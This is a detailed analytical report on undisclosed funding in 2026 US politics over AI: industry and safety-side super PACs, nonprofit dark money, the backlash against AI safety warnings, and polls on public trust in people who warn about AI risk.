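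Groups that oppose the AI industry have also had recruits who knew little about their organisers. Renee Spaziani helped to run a protest against a data centre in New Jersey after seeing a Facebook advertisement from a group called Humans First. She did not know that its leader had helped to organise the rally of 6 January 2021 until a journalist told her. She told Transformer that her focus was on the data centre (*The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*). Her organiser appeared to share her aim, whereas the child safety groups had found themselves working with a company they were trying to restrain.

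Futurism called the coalition a front group. The label fits what recruits saw, because the coalition's emails and website did not make clear who had created and funded it, but it fits the legal record poorly, because the committee's name included the sponsor's. Nobody has shown that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, and the company did not answer Gizmodo's questions. But OpenAI had said publicly that it valued Common Sense's credibility with parents, and the emails used that credibility without mentioning OpenAI.

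The exposure probably did not decide what happened to the ballot measure. Common Sense and OpenAI had already put it on hold in favour of talks with the legislature, after Common Sense met opponents in February. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined child safety advocates in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that it protected children too narrowly and limited families' right to sue. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," they wrote. These opponents knew who was behind the measure, and that was part of their objection. The recruitment emails lost OpenAI some trust among potential partners and gave critics an example to use for months. Public Citizen later wrote of "phony 'coalitions' to trick advocates".

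### The backlash of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI could cause human extinction. The post had 173 million views by late September. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that attention grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. People who wanted less regulation responded by attacking those who gave the warnings, often over who was funding them.

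Some critics said the resignation was staged. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher who founded an AI company, argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon had belonged to effective altruist circles before he joined the AI companies, and that the same network had helped publicise his departure. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed sincere. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thought Coxon had been "totally unaware" of how far the post would spread, because many similar warnings had gone unnoticed before. Friends may well have helped Coxon spread the post, but such help is ordinary in politics and does not suggest that anyone paid him. He also left two months before he would have received his company shares.

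Other articles criticised the organisations. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic backed groups issuing warnings about AI. That is true of some donors, but Coxon had accused Anthropic and its rivals of gambling with human survival, which is an odd message for a company to sponsor. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacked METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, for its chief executive's support for open borders and its work with RAND, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the US government. The article encouraged readers to distrust METR because of these associations, none of which was a hidden sponsor.

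The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and President Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, tried to find out whether the industry was organising the attacks. Tyler Johnston, who could not buy insurance after OpenAI's subpoena, published the analysis in Model Republic, which belongs to the Midas Project. He searched X for keywords, collected more than 10,000 posts with the help of AI tools, and identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the backlash. He then sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine existed before Coxon's resignation and rose sharply straight after it.

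Johnston found that accounts connected to the industry and the White House had produced and spread much of the material. These included the accounts of Leading the Future; Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helps fund it; and Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) group whose donors are not publicly known. Other prominent critics had no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed the warnings as hype from the AI companies. Johnston also acknowledged that "a large number of well-funded groups" were promoting the idea that AI is dangerous, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

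Johnston's evidence shows who was speaking, but is much weaker on whether they were coordinating. One would expect a burst of posts after the year's biggest AI story even from people who were merely annoyed by it. Johnston chose the accounts because they were pushing the backlash, so his data cannot show how large their share of the argument was. He did not run the same search on the safety side, where a similar burst surely occurred. The connections between the accounts are real, but most were already public, and an investor in AI who argues against regulation under his own name is not hiding anything. Johnston has reasons to dislike these companies and wrote as their opponent. That is no reason to doubt the posts he counted, but it is a good reason for a neutral researcher to repeat the work.

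Critics of the safety groups could point to large sums. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted $5.9 billion in spending by a network of donors around Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving, and the New York Post used the figure in a story about money for AI "doomerism". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, called the story deceptive. The Bull Moose Project's report put donations to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations together at $611 million, still a large sum but only about a tenth of the total. Moskovitz's foundation also gives heavily to causes such as malaria prevention. In the midterms, super PACs that wanted limits on AI spent $44.4 million, while those that opposed limits spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

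Some safety groups also keep their donors private. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* noted that the Secure AI Project, which lobbies for state laws, does not publicly disclose its funders. Its leader had worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years, so readers could guess where its money came from. The group replied that it worked with legislators of both parties, which did not answer the question about money. The complaint was fairer than most made that autumn, and the group could have settled it by publishing a list of its funders.

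However, a group that names its donors gives opponents something to attack, even when those opponents don't disclose their own. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a nonprofit that Leading the Future helps to finance. When Transformer asked him about his organisations, he described the publication's funders as "committed to an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". He could do so because Transformer's publisher names its donors. *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* reported that Leamer did not provide a donor list for Build American AI or for two other groups that Transformer asked about.

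### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action, announced in March 2026, promised to spend $100 million on the midterms in support of President Trump's AI agenda. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, led it, and Sacks endorsed it. In April an officer filed papers to dissolve the organisation, withdrew them 11 minutes later, and closed a related political committee the next day. By June Transformer could find no spending by the group, and *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that a YouTube video promoting its cause had 15 views. A spokesperson said that reports about the group's spending and structure were still accurate and that the closed committee had never been part of the plan.

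In November, Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* that a Utah company filing listed three directors for the group. Two were senior executives at Sacks' firm, Craft Ventures, and the third appeared to be a political consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors. Craft said it was "not a donor or involved in the group" and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. OpenAI says much the same about Greg Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future. The filing strengthens the case that people close to Sacks control the group, but it does not show where any money came from.

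Secrecy may have made this funder look larger than it was, although it usually makes funders look smaller. A super PAC that claimed to have $100 million would have to report its receipts within months, but a 501(c)(4) group can announce any sum and keep its accounts private until it files its tax return. Politicians deciding how to vote on AI in the spring of 2026 had no way to know whether the threat was backed by real money.

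Later reporting gives some support to Johnston's charge that the group takes part in covert campaigns. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, traced shortened links in social media posts and found that many passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays people to promote links. More than 80 influencers appeared to have taken part in at least two dozen campaigns related to AI, and most of their posts did not mention payment. One post was marked as an advertisement and named Build American AI.

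The link to Innovation Council Action is weaker. Some of the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, its senior policy adviser, but anyone could have paid to promote them. Urban Legend declined to comment, and most of its work is for clients with no connection to AI. Three of the promoted articles argued for caution about AI. The tracing is good evidence that someone paid, but the article's title leaves open who did.

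An earlier investigation had the same weakness. In April, Encode received a request for comment from "Michael Chen", a reporter at a news site named The Wire by Acutus, but Johnston could find no trace of him. In Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston concluded that AI had written the site's articles, several of which attacked the industry's critics. He also found links to Targeted Victory, a consultancy that works for the super PAC Leading the Future. The article's headline said that "OpenAI's super PAC" appeared to be funding the site, which blurred the distinction between the company and the super PAC, since OpenAI does not own or officially fund Leading the Future.

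It is unclear how all this affected the safety groups' credibility. Johnston thought the backlash was working, and he could cite the White House's posts as evidence. He also cited polling by Blue Rose Research, which suggested that AI had become more important to the public in one week of September than in the whole previous year. Many lawmakers were calling for regulation, and the accusations spread most easily among people who already opposed regulation. Nobody appears to have asked voters that month whether they had heard that effective altruists or AI companies were paying for the warnings, or whether it would matter to them.

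## AI political spending in the 2026 midterm elections

Election spending is better documented than the influencer posts and recruitment emails behind most accusations about hidden AI sponsors, so anyone can add up what the two big AI networks spent in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First Action wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites the writer Molly White's count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats. The two networks spent about $64 million between them.

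### Two networks, two legal forms

Leading the Future is a super PAC that passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic contests, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It does not buy advertisements about candidates itself. In October a third committee, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who favour data centres. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group that campaigns against strict regulation and does not publish its donors.

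Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group founded by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, funds three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which spends to support Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which is active in Republican contests. The third, Public First, raises money and passes most of it to the other two.

The spending figures in the table come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of White's tracker, and from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). They include reports filed after the vote. The donor figures stop at 30 September at the latest, so they exclude any gifts from the last weeks of the campaign.

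| | Leading the Future network | Public First Action network |
|---|---|---|
| Lead organisation | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) group |
| Total spent on candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $17.9 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $7.0 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | none |
| Opposing Republicans | none | $1.4 million |
| Super PACs' money from named donors | $75.9 million | $4.3 million |
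| Super PACs' money from unnamed donors | none on record | $24.3 million |

Gage's count in *The AI Factions* had the side that wants limits ahead, so it must have covered different committees or dates.

Four people gave nearly all of Leading the Future's recorded money. According to Transformer, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. NOTUS reported smaller gifts to the affiliated committees of $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway and $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, which shares its name with the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Axios reported in April that Leading the Future put its network's fundraising at over $140 million, and others have used a figure of $125 million. The gifts that the trackers itemise fall well short of both totals, which probably include pledges or money that went to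 Build American AI.

### Where $24.3 million came from

By the end of September, Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1.0 million to Public First. Each committee's report lists the donor only as Public First Action.

Unless the group broke its agreement with Anthropic, none of the company's $40 million can have paid for the transfers, and the whole $24.3 million must have come from other people or organisations. A company spokesperson told Transformer that "Anthropic restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" (*Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). Super PACs exist to influence elections, so the restriction rules out giving them any of that money.

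Some donors gave to the super PACs directly, under their own names. Transformer's tracker lists 16 individuals who together gave about $4.3 million. Six worked for Anthropic and gave $3.4 million of that, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and just over $1 million from Peter Lofgren, a member of its technical staff. The others included Michael Cohen, whose $500,000 was the largest gift from outside the company, and employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's own money was not spent on the elections, but its leaders and staff gave most of the money that the public can trace. Critics who treat Brockman's personal gifts as effectively OpenAI's should treat Amodei's the same way.

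Unnamed donors supplied more than four fifths of what the three committees raised, counting both kinds of money. The exact share is uncertain because about $1 million of Jobs and Democracy's receipts does not match any donor on the tracker's list. Some of that $1 million may be a refund, since in March the committee cancelled about $1 million of spending it had reported against Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois.

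Besides funding the three committees, the group gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund in Colorado and $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC backed by technology investors that was spending against Saikat Chakrabarti in a San Francisco House race. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online log of filings from a site that opposes such spending, recorded the $500,000 gift in May after the news outlet Punchbowl reported it. These gifts bring the money from unnamed donors that reached super PACs to at least $26.8 million.

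The restriction on Anthropic's gifts only partly separates the company from the elections. If Public First Action spends $40 million from Anthropic on advertising about AI policy, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections and still keep campaigning below half of its spending. Without Anthropic's money, the group would have had to fund the same amount of non-electoral spending from other sources. Anthropic's gifts also pay for work that the other donors might otherwise have had to fund.

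Little else is public about those donors. The group announced its total in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, and only $20 million of it had come from Anthropic at that point. Even if the total included gifts made directly to the super PACs, more than $55 million came from donors the group has never named, and it is unclear how many there were. The total is also the group's own figure, and as with Leading the Future's, there is no public filing to check it against.

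### Anthropic's unannounced condition

Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action early in the year, but for some weeks neither organization mentioned the restriction on the money. Bloomberg, the Washington Post, Transformer and others reported that it would finance the group's super PACs. Anthropic explained the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

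The misunderstanding probably helped the group. Looking like a match for Leading the Future may have attracted other donors and encouraged politicians to support regulation without fear of losing their seats. Transformer concluded that the group might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". That judgement didn't last, because the unnamed donors turned out to have plenty of money. But this episode, like the uncertainty over Innovation Council Action's promised $100 million, shows that a nonprofit can look stronger than it is when its finances are undisclosed. Anthropic has since stated the condition openly.

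People still credit Anthropic with the election money. Citation Needed's *Public First* described the super PAC network in October as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic" and added that critics suspect the company of seeking rules that suit its business. Anthropic may well be the nonprofit's largest single donor, and its staff are the largest named donors to the super PACs. But most of the committees' money came from donors nobody can identify, so Anthropic, as the best-known donor, gets the credit and the suspicion for everyone's money. This hurts a group that wants people to see its warnings as independent of any AI company. Publishing the donor list might reduce the harm, but it might also confirm the suspicion if the list were full of Anthropic shareholders.

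### The charge of inconsistency

In April, Transformer criticised Public First Action for demanding openness from AI companies while hiding its own donors. The undisclosed money then came to at least $5.5 million, and by September it was more than four times as large.

Transformer objected to nonprofits passing money from unnamed donors to super PACs, which would have to name those donors if they gave directly. At the time, Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit doing this. Transformer accepted that nonprofits have no vital need to publish who funds their educational events or polls.

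The group gave no reason for its secrecy beyond general policy. Its spokesperson instead spoke about its opponents, describing "an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Cohen, who considered the arrangement standard, said he had given directly to the super PAC to counteract the AI industry's political spending, and that Leading the Future "motivated me in particular".

The group does not appear to have used the usual defence of donor privacy, though some people who worry about AI work for companies whose leaders oppose regulation, and they might fear for their jobs. The filings offer some evidence against this concern, because Dillon Bowen, an OpenAI employee, openly gave $5,000 and Todor Markov, who works at Meta, gave $100,000. But the employees most afraid of their employers would not appear in a filing. Privacy is also easier to justify for an engineer's modest gift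 than for the millions that someone must have given for the total to reach $55 million.

Transformer's criticism is hard to dismiss as an industry attack, because the industry's allies accuse the publication of being on the safety side. There is no sign that the criticism reduced donations to Public First Action. The group announced the $80 million after the article appeared and said that $20 million had arrived in the previous ten days. It attributed the recent donations to a backlash against its opponents' spending. Donors who wanted openness could have given to the super PACs, as Cohen did, but most of the money went to Public First Action instead.

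### What the industry's side hides

Leading the Future does better in this comparison on one point, because its filings identify the people who paid for its election advertisements. It is less open about the rest.

The nonprofit Build American AI received at least $5 million from the super PAC Leading the Future and, according to Transformer, almost certainly has other donors. In May, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states and supported them with "paid awareness campaigns" run by the nonprofit. These were issue advertisements, so the group did not have to report the amounts to state election offices. Public First Action also ran issue advertisements. It praised Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, and in New Jersey it told voters that the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked them to call him in support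 of AI safeguards. Both networks' filings therefore omit some of what they did for politicians.

Filings list a $100,000 gift to Leading the Future from Perplex AI, which is technically a separate entity from the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity is a government contractor, and contractors may not spend money on federal elections. The sum is small and the link between the two is easy to see, but the arrangement puts Perplexity's money into an election that the company itself may not spend on.

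The larger complaint is about where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis in The Intercept, which found that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this violates federal disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. Super PACs must report both their donors and the recipients of their payments. If a super PAC pays a new company that then pays consultants and television stations, the public sees the first payment but may not see who ended up with the money. That could conceal high fees or payments to people whose involvement would embarrass the network. It could also be an ordinary way to keep rivals from studying its suppliers.

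The allegation remains unproved, and the FEC could not have voted to investigate it because it had no quorum throughout the campaign. The alleged money matches the unnamed money on the other side in scale, but it conceals something different. A voter who wanted to know whose interests were behind an attack on a candidate could find Andreessen's name in Leading the Future's reports, but only another organisation's name in most of Jobs and Democracy's.

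Donor disclosure also lagged on the industry's side. Building the Future spent $2.5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. It started advertising in mid-October, but the donor records on Transformer's tracker end on 30 September and show no receipts for the group. Anyone who knew that it belonged to Leading the Future's network could guess its donors, but not from its name alone. Public First Action's gift in Colorado relied on the same gap in the reporting schedule.

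### Advertisements that leave out AI

Both networks exist because of AI, but their advertisements often do not mention it, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in Google's archive of political advertisements, and also found that each network took opposite sides on President Trump depending on the audience.

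Leading the Future's donors paid for advertisements supporting candidates of both parties. In Utah, Think Big told voters that they could trust the Democrat Ben McAdams because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's committees also supported candidates of both parties in Texas, where Defending Our Values ran an advertisement for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy ran one for the Democrat Colin Allred. None of these four advertisements mentions AI.

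The committees' names are no more informative. Viewers who read an advertisement's disclaimer see names such as Think Big, American Mission, Jobs and Democracy or Defending Our Values, none of which mentions AI. Meta has financed its own committees in state elections, with names such as Forge the Future and Making Our Tomorrow. In the experiment by Ridout and colleagues, attack advertisements were more effective when their sponsors had unfamiliar names like these.

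Campaign consultants would call this normal, since an advertisement is supposed to win votes and voters in a Texas primary may care more about immigration than about safety tests for AI models. A group can sincerely want McAdams in Congress for his views on AI and still think attacking MAGA is the best way to get him elected. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake committee, which Leading the Future copied, spent heavily in 2024 on allies and possible allies in both parties. Koltai's findings do not show that any claims in the advertisements were false.

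The contradiction damages credibility because someone who saw both of a network's advertisements would learn that it believes neither, or at least that it does not care which is true. A donor list would not reveal this, because Leading the Future's donors were already public. The practice is more awkward for Public First Action, which accuses its opponent of hiding its aims and says that "Voters are firmly pro-safeguards". If that is right, an advertisement about safeguards ought to have worked. The two networks supported some of the same politicians. Defending Our Values spent $808,000 and American Mission at least $221,000 on Kevin Hern in Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary. Leading the Future endorsed Gottheimer in April. Hern was already the strong favourite, so both networks may have been buying goodwill with a likely winner.

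### The Bores primary

The two networks spent the most in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. Leading the Future set out to defeat Bores, the only candidate its network reported spending against all year. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* tracked the running totals of this spending.

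| Date of count | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores | Think Big, against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | $3.0 million | $4.1 million |
| 5 June | $3.5 million | $6.3 million |
| 13 June | $5.7 million | $6.8 million |
| 19 June | $8.3 million | $8.1 million |
| 22 June, the day before the vote | $10.8 million | $8.1 million |
| After the election | $15.0 million | $8.2 million |

Bores's opponents spent more for most of the campaign, and his supporters overtook them only in the last week. Jobs and Democracy's total kept rising after the vote as trackers processed later reports. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) put the two sides' combined spending at $21.3 million, which fits an October count of $13.2 million for Jobs and Democracy. With the group's most recent figure of $15.0 million, the total is about $23.2 million.

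Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Democrats who wanted AI regulation did not have to vote for Bores, so his loss does not show that voters rejected regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Voters could learn much more about the money opposing Bores than about the money supporting him. Filings had named the Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz since the winter, months before the vote, so Manhattan voters could look up who was funding the attacks on him or hear it from his allies. Most of the money supporting him came from unnamed donors. Jobs and Democracy received at most $5.3 million from sources other than Public First Action, a nonprofit, so at least $9.7 million of the $15.0 million it spent on Bores came through Public First Action.

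Even the named donors on the candidate's side were disclosed only after the primary. According to Transformer, four Anthropic employees gave Public First about $2.1 million between 8 and 11 June, and the committee sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy on 12 June. The gifts were legal, but the report naming the donors covered the quarter that ended on 30 June, a week after the primary. Whether voters can learn who funds a super PAC before an election therefore depends on when the donors give as well as on the law.

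Bores also had help from DREAM NYC, a New York super PAC. Transformer reported that a government accountability group saw the super PAC's ties to his campaign as possible illegal coordination.

Lasher defeated Bores, whose supporters had mostly unnamed donors and whose attackers had public ones. The result is weak evidence that disclosure affected the vote. Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as his attackers, most of it in the final three weeks, and there is no evidence that voters knew how either side was funded, or that Lasher would have lost if Public First Action had published a list of its donors.

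### Backing away from contested races

The industry's network became much more cautious after the primaries. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly in competitive races. Sledge's analysis of election filings and race ratings, published five days before the general election, found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future's network had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. It ended up spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

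Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger over data centres and jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, said that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The retreat may also have other explanations, since the main parties' own super PACs dominate close races, and an outside group can buy more gratitude in a safe seat, where the favoured candidate is almost certain to reach Congress. But there were other signs of trouble. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026), a report republished by Cedar News, said that a super PAC once touted as a "death star" for AI's critics was "flickering out".

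Opponents had also tried to make the money a liability. In April, advocacy organisations wrote to a group of Democrats whom Leading the Future had supported and urged them to reject its help. *Bleeding the Future*, the website of QuitGPT's boycott campaign against OpenAI, says that more than 50 grassroots organisations joined its call for politicians to refuse the super PAC's money, and describes the committee as the work of "ChatGPT & Palantir". The filings list Brockman, OpenAI's president, and a company of Lonsdale's, but no gift from OpenAI or Palantir. Disclosure of the donors' names made it easier for the campaign to link the super PAC to companies that voters know.

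This is the clearest evidence from 2026 of a political spender losing allies over its funding, and that spender had named its donors. The experiment by Dowling and colleagues with the invented group USA Forward was consistent with this. Nobody could boycott Public First Action's donors because nobody knew who they were. The comparison is imperfect because the two networks also wanted different things, and an industry asking for less regulation of an unpopular product would have had enemies whether or not it disclosed its donors.

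Some money from AI safety groups went into competitive seats. Jobs and Democracy, an affiliate of Public First Action, reported spending $599,000 against Gabe Evans, the Colorado Republican whom Manny Rutinel was challenging. Public First Action had helped Rutinel in June through a committee with no visible connection to AI. Jobs and Democracy opposed Evans in the autumn under its own name, but viewers still could not tell from that name that the group was connected to AI.

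### The November results

Graham, the candidate the AI industry spent the most on in a competitive race, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Two committees in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on the campaign, according to Stan, or $5.2 million, according to a later account by Citation Needed. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

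Andrews's nickname attacked Graham's position and did not depend on knowing who had paid for an advertisement. Still, it linked the candidate to an industry, as disclosure is supposed to let voters do. Building the Future was running advertisements for Graham under a name that did not mention AI, but Andrews raised the subject anyway.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, is less favorable to both networks, because most Republicans lost regardless of which side of the AI dispute supported them. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, and outside spending of every kind failed on the Republican side. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculated the share of each group's general election spending that supported winners or opposed losers. The share was 100 percent of $281.5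 million for WinSenate, the Democrats' main committee for Senate races, and 3 percent of $345.1 million for its Republican counterpart, SLF PAC.

Those numbers make the AI groups' record almost useless as a measure of trust. Groups that supported Democrats in November would have seemed to help their candidates, and groups that supported Republicans would have seemed to hurt theirs, whether or not they had published their donors. Safe seats are even less informative, because the candidate would have won without help. Primaries are a fairer test, since voters cannot rely on party. AI-backed candidates did well in them, including all five on 19 May and all four in Texas a week later. But some were incumbents or had Trump's endorsement, and both networks tended to choose favourites. In the same scorecard, 54 percent of all outside money in primaries backed the eventual nominee, which also makes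 a winning record there less impressive.

Election results also don't measure a group's credibility, because voters may elect a candidate without believing, or even noticing, the group that advertised for them. The campaign did show how people who follow politics closely behaved. Organisations asked candidates to refuse Leading the Future's money, and reporters spent months trying to trace Public First Action's. Neither kind of pressure kept the $24.3 million from reaching the super PACs, and Public First Action had still not said who gave it.

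## Polls on whom people trust about AI risk

Pollsters have asked more directly whether people believe those who warn about AI, which the midterm results could not show. In autumn 2025, Americans said they trusted university researchers and independent experts more than politicians, and usually more than AI companies. But those polls asked about broad categories of people, and few respondents to a later poll had heard of even the best-funded AI campaign group. None of the polls described here told people who funds an AI safety group and then asked whether they trusted it. Several of the polls' sponsors also campaign on AI policy, so their questions and summaries need checking.

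### Experts, nonprofits and companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The survey asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists AI researchers at universities first, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) gives a combined figure of 69 percent for international bodies and both kinds of researcher, so it doesn't show how many people would turn to nonprofit researchers, the category closest to risk advocates.

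Thirty percent of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact trusted nobody, as did 26 percent of those who knew most about what current systems can do. Such people ought to be a safety group's natural audience. The share was also high among people who had never used AI (35 percent) and among Republican women (31 percent). People who knew least about AI's abilities trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted the researchers.

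The order of the questions may have led more people to say they trusted the researchers. The survey described "superhuman AI" to respondents and asked them to rate reasons not to develop it, including human extinction. Bryson Gillette's report presents the trust question last. If the interviews followed the same order, people chose whom to trust on AI safety shortly after considering human extinction.

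Fathom, an organisation that recommends that independent bodies verify AI systems, conducted 2,036 interviews between 28 August and 4 September 2025. It asked how much people trusted various bodies "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". The table gives the answers as percentages, taken from Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025). They may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

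| | Trust a lot | Trust a lot or some | Do not trust | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent subject matter experts | 22 | 56 | 33 | 12 |
| Independent organisations | 18 | 54 | 36 | 10 |
| Nonprofit organisations | 16 | 51 | 36 | 13 |
| Technology companies developing AI | 20 | 50 | 42 | 8 |
| State government agencies | 14 | 44 | 47 | 8 |
| Federal government agencies | 14 | 42 | 49 | 8 |

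Fathom's summary says that Americans trust independent experts "far more than government or industry", but the experts' lead over AI companies was only six points. They also had the advantage of a flattering label, "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest". The summary also reports that 35 percent trust the federal government to govern AI, but that figure comes from a separate question about elected officials in Washington. Federal agencies did somewhat better.

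Trust in nonprofits was one point higher than trust in the AI companies, which is well within the survey's margin of error, and fewer people trusted nonprofits a lot. The nonprofits' main advantage was that fewer people distrusted them, partly because more people had no opinion. Democrats and Republicans trusted the experts at similar rates (59 and 56 percent), while independents were warier of the experts, the companies and the federal agencies.

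AI companies did much better in Fathom's survey than in the Future of Life Institute's. Fathom's respondents rated each body separately, so they could trust both an AI company and a university professor. The institute asked whom people trusted most, and a company that many people find acceptable can do badly on that question. Each survey's design produced a result that suited its sponsor's case, but neither sponsor needed to manipulate anything.

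### Doubts about the industry

University and media polls from 2026, whose sponsors have less at stake in AI policy, found negative public attitudes toward AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. The question covers every business that uses AI, which may explain why the figure is so far below Fathom's 50 percent for companies that develop AI.

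Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026 whether AI development was being led by people or organisations that represented their interests. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 5 percent said yes, 47 percent said no, and 46 percent chose "don't know enough", one of the options. Of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI, 64 percent said no, and of those who knew hardly anything, 69 percent chose "don't know enough".

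In the same poll, 76 percent of adults said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. Most of the public therefore agrees with Public First Action's demand that AI companies be open, though Quinnipiac did not ask how open advocacy groups should be.

An NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted between 27 February and 3 March 2026, found that they also trusted neither party to handle the problems AI will create (The Washington Times, 2026). In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, 23 percent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, while 64 percent trusted it not much or not at all. These results don't show that people trust AI's critics, since someone who distrusts companies, politicians and AI may also distrust groups that campaign against them.

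### A nonprofit researcher is not a campaign group

These polls do not prove that the public trusts AI safety groups. "AI researchers at non-profits" describes people who study a subject, not a group like Public First Action that finances super PACs. Fathom's category, "nonprofit," is even vaguer. It covers Public First Action, but also Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, which are legally nonprofits too and want lighter regulation. Some respondents may also have been thinking of unrelated charities, such as those for children.

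Hidden funding probably harms campaigners more than researchers. Researchers whose funders are unknown can still point to published work that others can check, although the clinicians who read about ghostwriting and financial conflicts also became suspicious of the data. Campaign groups mostly ask people to trust their judgement and motives. Some organisations do both kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute publishes survey research and urges legislators to act on it, so respondents told only its name might place it in either category.

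Trust in scientists could also become a partisan issue. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 and concluded that AI is not a polarised issue. But it found party differences in how far people trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A secret donor would be expected to damage this kind of trust. If one party's supporters already doubt scientists' goodwill, they will be more receptive to a story about an AI researcher's funding.

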